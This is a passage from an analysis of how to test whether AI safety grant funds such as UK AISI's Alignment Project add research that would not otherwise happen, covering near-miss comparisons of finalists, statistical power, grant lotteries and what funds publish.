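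For example, suppose a grant lets any team write four more papers, and three-quarters of the teams the NIH rejects find an equal grant elsewhere. The rejected teams then write three extra papers on average, so comparing them with funded teams gives an estimated effect of only one paper per NIH grant. But if the other funders had fixed budgets, they funded these teams instead of other work, and each NIH grant still added about four papers to the field.

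Results elsewhere vary. Benavente and colleagues found that Chile's national research fund increased the number of papers but not their quality. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a study of Russian medical researchers, found no effect on articles, citations or higher doctorates, with or without adjusting for how much applicants had published before. It also cites a study by Bohmer and colleagues in which physicists who won grants published about six more articles than those who didn't.

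### The same test for the Alignment Project

The natural comparison group for the Alignment Project's first round is the finalists who narrowly missed funding. According to UK AISI, the round received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 7.5% of applicants and 59% of finalists. That leaves 41 unfunded finalists, or slightly fewer if the "over 60" projects on the programme's own page is the more exact count.

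All the finalists passed the same first assessment, and each was meant to spend about four weeks improving their proposal with a UK AISI researcher. This makes the two groups more alike, but it also means that comparing them doesn't measure any benefit from the researcher's help.

The round had no single cutoff like Gavi's. Applications had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. Each sponsor could also score applications by its own criteria, according to UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A very good proposal may therefore have failed on one criterion, and calling it a near miss would be wrong. An evaluator would need the panel's scores from before the decisions. If those are too coarse, panel members could say which rejected proposals they would have funded next with another £5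 million.

The evaluator should then contact all 101 finalists one year and three years after the decisions, since most projects should last six to 24 months. These are the main outcomes to collect:

| Outcome | What to record | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Project done anyway | Whether the team did the proposed work, how much of it and how late | A project done at half the size a year later was partly additional |
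| Other funding found | Who paid, how much, when, and what that funder would have supported instead | Helps to estimate w, the share that other funders withdraw |
| Staff hired | How many people, and where each one worked before | Separates newcomers from people who left other safety groups |
| Topic changed | Subjects of the team's papers for three years before and after | Shows whether the grant redirected research or relabelled it |

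The records should cover whole teams. In American medical research, the largest effects of funding appear in papers that the lead researcher didn't co-author, because grants also pay for students and staff. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that collects AI safety grants from public sources, could help confirm what the unfunded teams report about their other funding.

The second outcome in the table can reverse the meaning of the first. Suppose other funders have enough money for 30 of the 101 finalists and will spend it on finalists whatever the pool does. Without the pool, 30 projects go ahead. If the pool pays for 60, the other funders pay for 30 of the remaining 41, so 90 go ahead and the pool has added 60. But comparing the two groups would show that 100% of the funded projects and 73% of the others went ahead. Applying that 27-point gap to the 60 funded projects would suggest that the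 pool added only about 16.

Staff moves can cause an error in the other direction. If a funded team hires the only postdoc on an unfunded project and that project collapses, the collapse will look like evidence that the grant added research. This will probably happen at least a few times, because few researchers can lead such work.

### How small an effect the test could find

With only 101 finalists, chance could hide a large effect. Suppose about half of the teams in each group hire a new researcher. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

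√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 41) = 0.101

or about 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. That is 28 points. If grants raised the share of teams that hire from 40% to 55%, the test would probably miss it.

Whether projects went ahead is easier to test, because nearly all the funded ones should. If 95% of the funded projects and 50% of the others go ahead, the difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 61. That is enough to reject both the claim that nearly every project depended on the pool and the claim that nearly none did.

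These figures are based on the assumption that the two groups are equally good, which makes the test look more sensitive than it would be. A regression discontinuity also has to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of a higher score. If scores are evenly spread and the analysis fits a straight line through them, the standard error nearly doubles, which raises the smallest difference the test is likely to detect from 28 points to 54. If being above the funding line raised the chance of a grant by only 60 points, as it did for Gavi, the figure would be about 90. One round of this size is therefore too small for the full method.

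Using the much larger group of applicants rejected at the first stage doesn't help much. UK AISI could compare the 101 finalists with the 101 best applicants it didn't shortlist, which would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 20 points. But only 59% of the finalists got a grant, so a grant would need to have an effect of about 33 points to produce a 20-point difference between the groups.

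Several funds could combine their records. The table assumes that each adds a round like the Alignment Project's.

| Rounds combined | Finalists | Smallest difference likely to be detected, treating the groups as equally good | The same, after adjusting for scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 28 points | 54 points |
| 2 | 202 | 20 points | 38 points |
| 4 | 404 | 14 points | 27 points |
| 8 | 808 | 10 points | 19 points |

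To combine their records, the funds would have to ask applicants the same questions at the same intervals and measure how far each applicant was from the cutoff of the fund they applied to. They would also need to match applicants across funds, since one fund may reject a team that another supports. The combined result is an average, so it could hide that one fund is very good and another adds nothing.

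A fund planning a new round can detect smaller effects with few applicants if it settles close calls by lottery. If 40 proposals are too close to separate and the fund draws 20 of them at random, it needs no adjustment for scores and could probably detect a difference as small as 44 points, compared with 54 points using all 101 finalists. A lottery also does little harm to the quality of the funded research, provided that the evaluators really can't tell the proposals apart.

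Missing replies may distort the results more than chance does, because grantees have to report to the fund and rejected applicants don't. Suppose 20 of the 41 unfunded projects went ahead, and 16 of those 20 teams reply to the survey, but only nine of the 21 teams that gave up do. Then 64% of the replies would come from projects that went ahead, when the true share is 49%. It would be well worth paying every finalist £500 to answer, which would cost about £50,000, or 0.2% of the £27 million.

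### Simpler checks

A fund without a comparison group can still learn something by asking grantees what they would have done without the money. This is the easiest check but also the most obviously biased, because grantees want to please a funder they may need again. Many also don't know what they would have done.

UK AISI already asks a version of the question for its Challenge Fund, which makes grants of up to £200,000. The fund is meant for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The Alignment Project's five criteria don't include this. Asking before the decision makes the bias worse, because the answer can affect whether the applicant gets the money.

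Before the decisions, an independent evaluator could ask finalists whether they would drop their projects without a grant, and withhold the answers from the panel. Comparing the unfunded finalists' forecasts with what they later did would help show how far to trust the grantees' forecasts. If 80% of all finalists said they would drop the project without a grant, but only half of the unfunded ones did, the fund should discount the grantees' forecasts by a similar amount.

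Tracking what co-funders spend before and after they join helps to estimate d and w, but Chen suspects that many donors' wealth rises and falls with AI company shares. If share prices rise, a donor's direct grants can grow after it joins and still be smaller than they would have been if it had not joined, so displacement can look like crowding in.

A crash would bias the comparison the other way, because every donor's cuts would look like displacement. Comparing members of the pool with similar donors who stayed out would remove some of the bias, but there are few such donors, and they may also react to the pool.

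Publishing scores would let outsiders run the near-miss comparison, but scores may change once people know that others will use them. An evaluator who knows where the funding line is can give a favoured team the extra point it needs, which makes the teams just above the line less comparable to those just below it. An unusually large number of scores just above the line would be a warning sign.

Publishing scores early can also affect the rejected applicants. Another funder might treat a near-miss score as a recommendation and fund the project, and comparing funded with rejected applicants would then understate what the pool's grants add. Releasing scores without names after three years would avoid most of this, though in a field this small some readers will guess who the applicants are.

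### What the funds publish

None of the main AI safety pools seems to publish enough for an outsider to run a near-miss test, and nobody seems to have published such a test. The Alignment Project comes closest to publishing enough because it gives the number of applicants at each stage and names its grantees, but it publishes neither the scores nor the names of the 41 unfunded finalists.

The fund's reporting records should show whether a team did the work it promised, but not whether it would have done that work without the grant. UK AISI told applicants that grantees have to declare other funding for their projects. The fund pays grantees monthly after they report on their milestones, and staff check the final report against the outcomes the grantee agreed to.

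Other funds list only the projects they supported, and some publish no list at all. Manifund's records itemise only a small part of AISTOF's giving, so a researcher who looked up a rejected applicant there might wrongly conclude that the applicant had found no other money.

The funds hold much better data than they publish. On Lightcone Commons and at SFF, evaluators' ranked lists already show which projects would have been funded next. The Alignment Project's panel would have to reconstruct that information. If the Long-Term Future Fund kept notes on as many narrowly rejected applications as it made grants (about 820), a simple comparison of the two groups could detect differences of about 7 percentage points, though some applicants would have to remember plans they made nine years ago.

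A fund can prepare for a later test by asking on its application form whether an evaluator may contact the applicant in the next three years, whatever the funding decision. The Alignment Project's form asked applicants to let the funders process their data, but its guidance doesn't mention a later evaluation. UK AISI may therefore need to ask the 41 unfunded finalists for permission before passing their details to anyone outside the institute.
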